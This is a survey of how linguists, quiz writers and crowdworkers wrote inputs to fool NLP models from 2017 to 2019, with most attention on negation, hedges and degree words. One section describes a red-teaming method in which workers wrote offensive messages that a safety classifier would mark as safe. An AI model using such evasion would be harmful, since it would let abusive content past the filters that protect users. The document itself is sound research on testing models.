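# The linguistic phenomena people used to fool language-processing models, 2017 to 2019

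## Who the breakers were, what they attacked, and what counted as a break

Natural language processing, or NLP, covers computer systems that handle ordinary human language, such as programs that sort reviews, filter abuse or answer questions. By the mid-2010s, researchers built most of these systems by training a statistical model on labelled examples and then scoring it on further examples from the same source. The scores were often high, but they were weak evidence of how well a model handled constructions that were rare in the source, since a model can ignore a rare construction with almost no effect on its average score. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, gave the example of negation, which is infrequent enough that a model is penalized only slightly in training for ignoring it.

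Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups tested models by asking linguists, trivia writers and paid online workers to write English that a reader would understand but a model would get wrong. These writers are called breakers, and the people who supply the models are called builders. Both terms come from Build It Break It Fix It, a computer security contest about finding flaws in programs. A break is generally a valid input that a model gets wrong. Garbled or mislabelled sentences are not valid, because a model's error on one isn't evidence of a flaw in the model. Most of the human-written breaks from these years come from four collections, each with its own rule for what counted as a break.

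### The tasks and the models

A sentiment classifier labels a text positive or negative. In the instructions for the 2017 contest *Build It, Break It*, "The acting is superb" is a positive sentence about a film and "This movie tried to be entertaining but failed" is a negative one. A toxicity classifier labels a message offensive ("You're an idiot") or safe ("I love to cook").

In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). "Bill bit John" entails "John got bitten", contradicts "Bill has never bitten anyone", and is neutral towards "John needed stitches". In question answering, the model must produce the answer itself. For example, it should return *Madama Butterfly* when asked which Puccini opera is about an American lieutenant's affair with Cio-Cio San.

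The simplest models of the period were bag-of-n-grams models, which record which words and short word sequences a text contains, but not how its sentences are structured. Cho (2017), in *Strawman*, entered one in the contest as a deliberately naive baseline. The model turned each word and each pair of adjacent words into a list of numbers, averaged the lists, and classified the average. Cho expected it to have trouble with any expression of more than two words whose meaning is not the sum of its parts.

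A convolutional network slides a window, typically three to five words wide, along the sentence and keeps each pattern detector's strongest response, wherever it occurs. A recurrent network processes the sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward, so an early word can in principle affect how the network treats a late one. Recursive networks, a related design, combine words along the branches of the sentence's grammatical tree.

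BERT (October 2018) and RoBERTa (July 2019) changed the field. Their developers pretrain them on large amounts of raw text before training them on labelled examples for a task. Whether a break came before or after BERT therefore matters a good deal in judging it.

### The 2017 contest

At a 2016 workshop, panel moderator Chris Dyer claimed to be able to devise a failing example for any model built without linguistic knowledge, and most of the panel agreed. Ettinger and colleagues turned that claim into a competition, Build It Break It, The Language Edition.

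Builders received 6,921 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. The organisers had removed the neutral ones, so every sentence counted as positive or negative. Breakers then received about 500 fresh review sentences, along with the systems' outputs on a separate set of 500. They chose a sentence, wrote a second version as close to it as possible, and labelled both. The organisers allotted them twelve days with the sentences and one week with the outputs.

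Six sentiment systems were tested on the breakers' examples. Outside teams entered only three of them: Cho's Strawman and two convolutional networks from the University of Melbourne, one trained on labelled phrases and the other on whole sentences. The organisers added a bag-of-n-grams model of their own, a recursive network from Stanford and another convolutional network from Oxford. None was a pretrained model of the kind that came later. The contest also had a question-answering task, but it drew only one breaker team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and no outside builders. The organisers analysed only the sentiment results.

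Four teams broke sentiment systems, and only two of them wrote their sentences by hand. *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, 2017) came from a team of two at Utrecht University, and *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) came from a larger group at Ohio State University. The Ohio State group submitted 99 pairs and found even that number hard to reach, because many of their tricks needed a particular construction that too few of the roughly 500 source sentences contained.

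The Melbourne entry was mostly automated. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, trained a program to find the words whose removal most affected their own sentence-trained network, then had it substitute synonyms or antonyms from a dictionary database. People then repaired the grammar and discarded sentences with doubtful labels, which left 42 pairs. VTeX, a company in Vilnius, retrained a text generator on positive and on negative reviews, used it to rewrite the test sentences, and picked about 100 of the results by hand. The published percentages fit a total of 287 pairs, of which 148, just over half, came from the two teams that wrote by hand.

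### Minimal pairs and break rates

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small, identifiable way. Linguists usually use the term more strictly. In *BLiMP*, a benchmark for testing grammatical knowledge, one sentence of each pair is acceptable English and the other is not, and the difference isolates a single point of grammar. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026) still test language models with such pairs. In the contest, both sentences were meant to be good English, and the edit could reverse the label or leave it unchanged. The organisers gave the example of "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a crude system might read "mad" as negative.

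A system breaks on a pair if it classifies exactly one of the two sentences correctly, no matter which one. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil took a review that credited the actor Bettis with a "humorless intensity that's unnerving", labelled negative, and changed the last word to "hilarious", labelled positive. The sentence-trained Melbourne network broke on this pair because it classified both versions as negative, which was wrong for the edited sentence. The organisers' bag-of-n-grams model also broke, because it classified both as positive, which was wrong for the original.

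A pair did not count as a break if the system got both sentences wrong. In another Utrecht pair, "staggering emotional power" became "staggering emotional pain", and the breakers labelled both versions positive. This pair broke Strawman, which got the first version right and the second wrong, but not the Stanford network, which got both wrong.

The organisers did not count a pair as a break if a system failed on both sentences, because they wanted to find the limit of what the system could do, and failing on both does not show where that limit is. But the rule makes weak systems look better than they are. Mahler and colleagues noticed that two of the networks had respectable break rates on the Ohio State pairs but some of the worst accuracy. Much of this gap seems to come from those networks answering "neutral", which was always wrong because the contest had no such label.

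The break rate is the share of a breaker's pairs that break a given system. A system that labeled each sentence by coin toss would break on half of all pairs. A system that gave every sentence the same label would break on every pair in which the edit reverses the label, as it does in 87 of Ohio State's 99 pairs. A high break rate on such pairs therefore means the system often failed to change its answer when the meaning changed.

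Published break rates use different denominators. Mahler and colleagues give a mean break rate of 72.6% for their pairs across the six systems, while the table in Li and colleagues' paper gives between 34% and 39% for the same pairs and systems. The lower figures divide the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences, which is twice the number of pairs. The overall percentages in Ettinger and colleagues' report also divide by the number of sentences, so Strawman's 25.43% corresponds to 146 broken pairs out of 287, or about 51%.

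The organisers scored each breaker team by multiplying its break rate against each system by that system's accuracy on the development sentences, then averaging the products. They did this so that breaking a good system counted for more than breaking a poor one.

Label checking was the contest's weakness. A wrong label could make a system's correct answer count as a break, but the breakers' own labels were the official ones and nobody formally validated them. The organisers did supply crowdsourced labels for comparison. Ettinger and colleagues later found some of the labels questionable and some of the edits too large to be minimal. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil chose their labels by asking whether they would watch the film based on the comment, and whether a five-star rating would be likely to accompany it. They warned that other people might judge differently.

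### Quizbowl questions written against a live model

Quizbowl is a trivia competition for schools and universities. Each question is a paragraph of clues that run from obscure to easy, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited people who already wrote such questions and showed them how the model responded as they typed, which the contest's breakers never saw. The screen displayed the model's five best guesses, where in the question it first reached the right answer, and the words that had most influenced it.

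One author was writing a question about Johannes Brahms and began with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model immediately answered correctly. Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, so the author replaced it with a description of his post at the Vienna Musikverein, and the model's top guess became Chopin.

The collection holds 1,213 questions by 115 authors. They wrote 807 against an information retrieval system, which matches the words of a question against stored text, and 406 against a recurrent network. An author succeeded by making the model answer wrongly or by delaying its correct answer, so success was measured by the model's accuracy after a given portion of the question, not as a yes-or-no break. Some questions did not succeed, because authors who could not fool the model could give up and submit what they had.

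Wallace and colleagues also tested the questions on people, which the contest had not done. Experienced players heard sixty of the new questions mixed with sixty from a national high school championship. They answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the old, a difference that could be chance, and they answered the new ones earlier. The new questions were hard for the machine but not for people who play quizbowl, though the test is weaker evidence about people who don't.

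### Offensive messages that pass as safe

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used crowdworkers as the breakers and added a repair stage. The starting model was a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Workers had to write a message that they considered offensive but the model marked safe, and they had two tries to earn each point. "Offensive" meant unfit for a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. After collecting 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the model on them and started the next round, in which both the original classifier and the newest one had to mark a message safe for it to count as a break.

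They ran three such rounds with single messages, collecting 3,000 in all, and a further round in which workers replied to part of a conversation. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no model to beat, so readers can see how people's language changes when they are trying to fool a classifier as well as be offensive.

In this design, a break was an offensive message that every model in the round classified as safe. Harmless messages wrongly flagged as offensive were not collected. The worker who wrote each offensive message also labeled it. The researchers took safe messages from an existing set of small talk and added nine for every offensive one. Two independent reviewers checked each safe message.

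### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) presents the largest of the four collections, also called Adversarial NLI, or ANLI. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses in three rounds, A1, A2 and A3. Each worker received a target label and a short passage as the premise, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The worker then saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in A1 and ten times in the later rounds.

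Workers in A1 tried to fool a large BERT model. In A2 they faced a set of RoBERTa models whose training data included A1. The program picked one of these models at random each turn so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. A3 used a stronger set of models also trained on A2, and it drew passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

ANLI also had the strictest label checking. Two other people judged each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. A break here is a wrong prediction on a pair whose label these verifiers confirmed. Agreement in each round was between 0.68 and 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs are all verified breaks. The training set of 162,865 pairs also includes unchecked hypotheses that the model got right,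 so not all of ANLI should be treated as breaks.

The BERT model that workers tried to fool in A1 scores exactly zero on the A1 test set, because the set contains only examples it got wrong. Dinan and colleagues' original classifier likewise catches none of the messages they collected. These zeros don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The share of workers' hypotheses that became verified breaks is a closer measure, at 18% in A1 and between 8% and 9% in A2 and A3, but it is still a rate under deliberate attack.

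Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later analysed the contents of ANLI's development pairs. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 pairs with up to 40 kinds of inference, and tagged a phenomenon only where a person would need it to reach the label. A second expert checked a subset, but most claims about particular phenomena in ANLI rest on the first linguist's judgement.

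### Hand-written, automated and template-built evidence

Researchers also wrote challenge sets in these years. These are a different kind of evidence because they probe chosen phenomena without trying to match how often they occur in real text. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, generated new NLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In 2018, Naik and colleagues had instead reduced the overlap by adding "and true is true" to existing hypotheses. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, all generated from templates that linguists wrote.

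Templates provide enough sentences of one construction to measure it properly, which the contest did not. Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests on their 99 pairs, partly because they could not tell whether the pairs were a fair sample of hard cases. But a template only tests what its author already suspected. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* describes a related trade-off for automated methods, which produce more sentences but lose some certainty that each one is grammatical and correctly labelled.

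The human evidence is uneven across phenomena. Evidence on hedging comes mainly from the contest, and evidence on negation and sarcasm comes mainly from the contest and the offensive messages. Quizbowl is the main source for paraphrase, and ANLI is the main source for numbers and coreference. World knowledge appears in all four collections. Most of what is known about lexical overlap, the degree to which two texts share the same words, comes from researchers' challenge sets rather than from these collections.

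The table gives one short example of each phenomenon. Williams and colleagues wrote the word-order example as an illustration, the coreference example comes from the contest organisers' instructions, and breakers wrote the rest.

| Phenomenon | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "has not quite brought it off" becomes "has quite brought it off" | Mahler and colleagues |
| Hedging | "is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" becomes "could have been" one | Staliūnaitė and Bonfil |
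| Sarcasm | An actor is terrific; an actor is "terrific", in scare quotes | Mahler and colleagues |
| Numbers | The number that is 150 more than the Spartans at Thermopylae (450) | Wallace and colleagues |
| Paraphrase | "taking of one's own life" becomes "self-inflicted method of death" | Wallace and colleagues |
| Word order and lexical overlap | "Bill bit John" against "John bit Bill" | Williams and colleagues |
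| Coreference | The club UCD were champions "when they beat St Vincents": who beat someone? | Ettinger and colleagues |
| World knowledge | "light as a feather" becomes "light as a brick" | Mahler and colleagues |

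## Negation and double negation

A single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving almost every other word in place, so negation was an obvious tool for the breakers. In the 2017 sentiment contest, they added or removed a separate negative word, negated a word with a prefix such as "un-", or negated something already negative. Neither of the teams that wrote sentences by hand gives a break rate for negation alone, so the evidence from the contest is a handful of sentences, some with a count of how many of the six systems failed.

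### The forms breakers used

The simplest edit removed the word "not". Mahler and colleagues changed a reviewer's remark that a screenwriter took a risk and "has not quite brought it off" to "has quite brought it off". Four of the six systems got the positive version wrong. The researchers acknowledged that many people find "quite brought it off" archaic or pretentious, whereas "not quite" is an everyday phrase. The odd wording may have contributed to some systems' errors as much as the missing negation did.

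Two other edits only added a prefix to a word. In "a remarkably convincing examination of heroism", "convincing" became "unconvincing", and in "a great big ball of entertainment", "entertainment" became "anti-entertainment". Again, four of the six systems misread each edited sentence.

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, of the Utrecht team, supplied the double negation. They took a negative review, "It's harmless, sure, but it's also charmless", and added "not" twice to get "It's not harmless, sure, but it's also not charmless", which they labelled positive. The ending "-less" already negates "charm", so "not charmless" means that the film has at least some charm. The reader also has to follow the contrast, because "sure" and "but" mark the first point as a concession and the second as the main one. Many of the systems had difficulty with both sentences, though the team gives no count. Failing on both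 did not count as a break, so a break rate would understate how hard this pair was.

### Scope, and why counting words fails

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence whose meaning it reverses. In "the film is not good", the scope is "good". In "has not quite brought it off", the scope is the whole phrase "quite brought it off", so the "not" affects words several places away. A reader has to find the scope, work out what it means, and reverse that meaning. Mahler and colleagues expected their edits to fool any system that could not represent scope.

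The simplest kind of sentiment classifier gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero, so it has no way to let "not" reverse the meaning of another word. Suppose it has learned a weight of +0.2 for "harmless", −1.5 for "charmless", −0.6 for "not" and zero for everything else. The original Utrecht sentence scores −1.3, correctly negative. The edited sentence contains "not" twice and scores −2.5. The edit made the review positive, but the classifier still labels it negative, by a wider margin than before.

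No choice of weights would solve the problem, because negation reverses the meaning of other words and this classifier can only add a fixed amount for each "not". To score "The film is good" above zero and "The film is not good" below it, the classifier needs a negative weight for "not". But it needs a positive weight to score the original Utrecht sentence below zero and the version with two extra "not"s above it.

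Counting pairs of adjacent words, as bag-of-n-grams models do, helps a little. The model can learn a separate weight for "not good" if the pair is common enough in its training reviews. "Not charmless" is probably too rare, and "not quite brought it off" has no adjacent pair containing both "not" and "brought". Negation inside a word is a different problem, because a model that treats each word as a unit doesn't connect "unconvincing" with "convincing". If "unconvincing" was rare in its training data, words such as "remarkably" and "heroism" will determine the label.

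But word counting can't explain all the failures. Only two of the six systems, Strawman and the organisers' baseline, worked this way. Four systems misread each of the Ohio State sentences above, so at least two of the more complex networks must have failed on each one. Those networks could pick up longer patterns, but evidently had not learned from the training reviews to use them reliably for negation.

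### Negations that broke no system

Some of the negation edits broke none of the six systems. In one, the Ohio State team changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and labelled both versions negative, presumably because the second is faint praise. Another edit changed "Unlike Raiders" to "This movie is not like Raiders" in an unfavourable comparison of a film with *Raiders of the Lost Ark*.

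Mahler and colleagues did not accept these apparent successes, because a system could have reached the correct answer in two ways. It might have understood that a film can escape the bottom of the list and still be bad, or it might have spotted the word "worst" and ignored the "not". It is impossible to tell from the pair which happened, so the team concluded that such items would have been better left out.

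The problem affected all 12 pairs in their submission whose two sentences shared a label. None of these pairs broke more than half of the systems, because each edit left enough of the original wording to reveal the answer. To test whether a model understands a negation, a breaker needs a pair on which keyword spotting gives the wrong answer, usually one where the negation changes the label.

### When "not" becomes the cue

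Models also made the opposite mistake, giving the negative word too much influence. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of 100 errors that a leading recurrent network made on MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset drawn from many kinds of text. They attributed 13% of these errors to the model treating a word such as "no" or "not" as a sign of contradiction. In one example, the premise was that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling. The hypothesis that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended" follows from this premise, but the model labelled it a contradiction.

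Another 5% of the errors came from contradictions that contained opposites but no explicit negation. For example, the model answered "entailment" when the speaker in the premise said "Have her show it" and the hypothesis had him telling her to hide it. Both kinds of error are consistent with the model having learned to associate negative words with contradiction, a pattern that crowdworkers introduced when they wrote the training data.

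*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed how well a model could perform by relying on cues like this. The model's task is to read a claim and a reason, then choose between two warrants, assumptions that could link the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

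BERT's best result in 20 training runs was 77%, just below the average of about 80% for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because choosing the correct answer seemed to require knowledge about the world that nobody had given the model, so they looked for words that could give away the answer. The strongest clue was "not".

In 64% of the items, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not", and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. In the training data, the cue applied to 66% of items and was right in 65% of them, but on the test set it was right only 52% of the time. Following this rule and guessing on the remaining items would score about 60% on the training set but less than 52% on the test set, so "not" alone cannot account for BERT's 77%. It was one of many cues, along with common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as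 "will not". On the items that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less than the simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler patterns.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. A model that depended on reasoning should have dropped to about 50% without the argument that the warrant is supposed to complete, but BERT still reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This explanation is less reliable than it looks because it uses only the best runs. The median score was 67.5% with warrants alone and fell to 57.4% when BERT also saw the reason.

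In their final experiment, Niven and Kao built a test set containing every argument twice, once with its original claim and once with the claim negated. Each wrong warrant supports the opposite of the claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right one. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original arguments, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. At the least, its choice of warrant hardly depended on the claim.

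### Negation in Adversarial NLI

Crowdworkers trying to fool stronger models used more negation in each round. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, the answer depended on a negation in 5.6% of the development pairs in A1, 9.8% in A2 and 15.8% in A3. Their negation tag covers "no", "not" and "never" as well as prefixes such as "un-". The two annotators agreed on this tag for 95% of the pairs they both examined, which makes it one of the more dependable tags in the scheme.

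These percentages measure how common negation was among the pairs that fooled a model, not how often models failed on negation, so the rise does not show that models were getting worse at it. The share of pairs that involved numbers fell by half between A1 and A3, so other phenomena could make up more of the total. The wider range of texts in A3 may also have contributed to the rise. A cautious reading is that negation remained useful to the workers after some of their other methods had become less effective.

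Training on ANLI barely improved RoBERTa's score on a separate test of negation. Nie and colleagues used the negation stress test of Naik and colleagues, which adds "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis without changing the correct answer. On text of the same kinds as the training data, RoBERTa scored 61.9% without ANLI in its training data and 62.2% with it. On other kinds of text, it scored 61.9% either way. Nie and colleagues include negation among the tests for which ANLI training "appears to be particularly useful", but their results for RoBERTa, the only model they tested both with and without it, don't support that.

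The same RoBERTa models scored about 91% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so adding a meaningless phrase lowered their score by almost 30 points. It is less clear how much of that drop was due to negation. In the test's original trial, Naik and colleagues found that the models gave more false answers of "neutral", rather than the false answers of "contradiction" they would be expected to give if the "not" had misled them. They mainly blamed the extra words, which made the two sentences look less alike.

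Their own scores suggest the wording still mattered. All six models in that trial scored between 3 and 10 points lower with "and false is not true" than with "and true is true", on text of the same kinds as their training data. Even so, the test measures whether a model can ignore an irrelevant negation, whereas in the ANLI pairs tagged for negation, the model has to use the negation to reach the answer. This may be why training on those pairs helped so little.

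Training on the distracting phrase helped only with that phrase. After Naik and colleagues added it to the training data of a simple recurrent network, the network's score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", the network scored 49.0%.

### Negation in later language models

Language models still had problems with negation after 2019. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues of GPT-3 and related models. Those models were often insensitive to negation, and larger ones did no better or even worse, unless their developers had also trained them to follow instructions. These findings are now mainly of historical interest.

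Two tests from 2026 found that negation could still cause errors. Both tests used questions rather than the breakers' film reviews, and neither included the strongest models available at the end of that year.

Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from a short statement. For example, they gave the statement "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is no. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the scores mostly reflect immediate answers.

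On average, the models were right 52.3% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. These drops may overstate the models' difficulty with "not" because, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, the question is ambiguous. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can be a request for agreement, and someone who hears it that way will properly answer yes. Claude Opus 4.7 said yes to 66.4% of the questions with "not" and only 10.0% of those with "incorrect" or "invalid", as one would expect if it often took the "not" questions as requests for agreement.

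The clearer wordings are better evidence that negation lowered accuracy, because they have only one natural reading. Across all the models, accuracy was 71.0% for questions that began "Is it true that" and 58.4% for "Is it false that". The drop varied widely between models, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, was right on 91.5% of the questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid".

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used less ambiguous, though stranger, questions. They inserted a negation into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" to get "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any other city would answer. Among the questions a model had originally answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The rate depended heavily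 on the material. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer on about 26% of the questions from one set about images, but on about 65% of those from a set of reasoning problems. People seldom ask questions like these, so the rates are weak evidence of how often negation causes trouble in ordinary use.

The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident of it. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four smaller models whose parameters are public. In these models, negation mainly weakened the original answer, "Madrid", and strengthened a favoured substitute of the same type, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" was strong enough, the model still gave that answer. The substitute could also cause errors, since a model that favours "Paris" for negated questions about capitals is especially likely to fail when asked what is not the capital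 of France.

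## Hedges, modal verbs and degree words

A reviewer can cancel praise without using a negative word such as "not". "The film could have been gorgeous" includes the word "gorgeous", but readers understand that the film wasn't. Hedges such as "supposedly", modal verbs such as "could" and "should", and degree words such as "too" and "enough" can change how strongly a writer endorses the rest of a sentence. Linguists call this speaker commitment.

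Such words were very effective in the 2017 contest. The Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, scored highest of the four breaker teams, with 31.17 against 28.66 for Ohio State. They found the most errors in examples with words that carry a judgement but are neither positive nor negative on their own, such as "too", "enough", "hardly", "supposedly" and "barely". They don't say how many of their pairs used each word.

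### Praise the reviewer no longer asserts

For one of its sentence pairs, the Utrecht team took "Munich is more measured and classy than Spielberg's action-adventures", which most systems correctly labelled positive, and put "hardly" before "more". Only about half of the systems labelled the new sentence negative. "Hardly" works almost like "not" here, so a model has to identify its scope, as with ordinary negation.

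Modal verbs can require readers to infer an opinion that the sentence doesn't state. Readers of "Pride and Prejudice could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" infer that the film is bad, because a reviewer who admired it would have written "is". Almost all of the systems labelled the direct statement correctly but mislabelled the hypothetical one. The team got the same result with "try to", which suggests that the person failed.

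Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State also used a verb of attempt. A reviewer had written that a film's two female leads "offset these distractions" by having so much fun that it becomes contagious. The team changed "offset" to "keep trying to offset", and four of the six systems got the edited sentence wrong. Its negative label is debatable, though, because the sentence still describes the fun as contagious.

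The Ohio State and Utrecht teams both edited the fragment "An exceptional science fiction film". The Ohio State version began "Many have told me this is an exceptional science fiction film" and added "but I simply can't see why". Five of the six systems missed the change. The Utrecht team turned the fragment into a question, "Is this an exceptional science fiction film...?", and many systems failed to recognise it as negative. The question is the weaker test because it expresses doubt only if the reader takes it as rhetorical.

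A reviewer can also turn criticism into praise by quoting it and then rejecting it. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil put a hostile verdict beginning with "Flawed" inside quotation marks and followed it with "What do they know." The reviewer is disagreeing with the critics, but none of the systems recognized this.

A model that relies mainly on emotive words is unlikely to change its answer after any of these edits, because "classy", "gorgeous" and "exceptional" are still there. The effect of words such as "could", "told" and "is" depends on the phrase they introduce. They appear in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so they probably carry little weight on their own.

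### "Too willing" and "just willing enough"

The effect of a degree word similarly depends on the words around it. In one Ohio State pair, a reviewer compared the film *Stealth* with the war films of Jerry Bruckheimer and Michael Bay and judged it "just too dumb to make the grade". The team changed this to "just dumb enough to make the grade" and labelled it positive. Five of the six systems got the new version wrong.

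"Too dumb to make the grade" means that the film doesn't make the grade, while "dumb enough to make the grade" means that it does. A reader must therefore combine the degree word with both the adjective and the verb phrase. "Too" often signals a complaint, but "too clever to insult its audience" is a compliment. A classifier that gives "too" and "enough" fixed weights cannot represent how their effect depends on the surrounding words.

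Another Ohio State pair broke all six systems. The original review described a film as "a bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that was "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The breakers changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" and labelled the edited version positive. In the predictions that Ettinger and colleagues published, every system labelled both sentences negative, so each was right about the original and wrong about the edited version.

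Ettinger and colleagues concluded that none of the systems could infer the positive effect of "just ... enough" in a previously negative context. If the edited sentence is positive, as labelled, all six failed to do so in this case. But they may not have understood "a little too willing" in the original either, because "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird" were enough to produce the correct answer. They might also read "just enough" correctly in a milder sentence, with fewer negative words to outweigh it. The positive label is open to question as well, since some readers would avoid a film that is "sometimes repulsive" even if its strangeness is well judged.

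The organisers acknowledged that they would need several pairs testing the same phenomenon to draw firmer conclusions. "The film is a little too long" and "The film is just long enough" would make a better test, because the other words offer few clues to the right answer. A system that got many such pairs right would have to be using the degree words.

In another pair, the Ohio State team changed "could have been a family blockbuster" to "should have been a family blockbuster" and labelled the new version positive. Five of the six systems gave a different answer. But "should have been" can mean either that the film deserved success or that it failed to live up to expectations, so a negative answer is reasonable and counts as an error only because of the label the team chose.

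### Trying and managing

Inference tasks avoid some of these disputes over taste because their questions are about what happened. "She managed to escape" implies that she escaped, whereas "She tried to escape" leaves the outcome open. Linguists call "managed to" a veridical context, unlike "tried to", because a reader can infer that the claim inside it is true.

In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT had learned this difference. They took 1,498 sentences from MultiNLI, covering 137 verb constructions such as "manage to" and "realize that". For each sentence, they asked whether the claim inside it followed, for example whether "He attempted to overcome the sensation" implies "He overcame the sensation". They then asked the same about a negated version of each sentence, which gave 2,996 pairs.

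Three people rated each pair on a scale from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). Ross and Pavlick converted the average ratings into the three NLI labels and compared them with the answers of a BERT model trained on the rest of MultiNLI. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the converted labels for some of the verb groups.

| Verb group | Sentences | Match, original sentence | Match, negated sentence |
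|---|---|---|---|
| "manage to", "begin to" and similar | 100 | 57% | 73% |
| "attempt to" | 28 | 11% | 71% |
| "try to", "hope to" and similar | 935 | 21% | 44% |
| "refuse to", "decline to" and similar | 55 | 93% | 2% |
| All verbs | 1,498 | 34% | 44% |

BERT did worst on original sentences whose verbs leave the outcome open. People don't treat these verbs as strictly neutral. When people were told that most visitors "prefer to linger in Formentera", they leaned towards believing that the visitors do linger, giving an average rating of 1.3. BERT exaggerated this tendency and predicted entailment with near certainty.

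The match rates somewhat understate BERT's performance, because sorting the ratings into three labels discards differences of degree. BERT's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 for the original sentences and 0.57 for the negated ones, so BERT often ranked the pairs in roughly the right order.

BERT's predictions also depended on a verb's position in the sentence, not just its presence. When Ross and Pavlick made "fail" or "forget" the main verb of other sentences, the predictions moved close to those for genuine sentences with these verbs. Putting the same verbs inside the embedded claim had almost no effect on predictions for sentences without negation. But making "attempt" the main verb of such sentences also changed little, which suggests that BERT treated "attempted to" much like an ordinary verb, as if the event had taken place.

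### Who is committed to what

Reported opinions and doubting questions raise a related problem, because a model has to separate what a speaker mentions from what the speaker believes. Ohio State University's *Evaluating state-of-the-art models of speaker commitment* gives the example that someone who says "John did not discover that Bill lied" is committed to Bill having lied, but someone who says "John didn't say that Bill lied" is not.

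In *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) tested BERT on 556 items from the CommitmentBank, a collection of passages from newspapers, fiction and conversations. Each passage contains a claim introduced by a verb such as "think", within a negation, a question, a conditional or a modal expression. At least eight people had rated how certain the speaker was that the claim was true. The researchers kept only the items for which at least 80% of the ratings fell under the same label.

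A set of five hand-written rules, one of which labelled any claim after "I don't think" a contradiction, scored 71.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. BERT scored 66.7 when trained only on MultiNLI, and 85.3 after further training on 250 CommitmentBank items. People scored 95.8.

Even the best BERT model did much better where the simple rules worked, scoring 89.4 on the 203 test items the rules got right and 68.5 on the 47 they got wrong. In one of those 47, a speaker complains that people "pretend I'm someone called Franz Kafka" and adds that maybe they really thought so. BERT answered that the speaker was Franz Kafka. The passage implies the opposite, but a reader has to combine the earlier complaint with the sentence containing the claim to see this.

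### Belief and uncertainty in later language models

More recent tests often measure whether a model can acknowledge a belief without endorsing it. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues put 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs to 24 language models. When users stated a false belief, models tended to correct it instead of acknowledging that the user held it. GPT-4o and models released after it were 34.3% less likely on average to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. When the belief was a third person's, as in "Mary believes that...", accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

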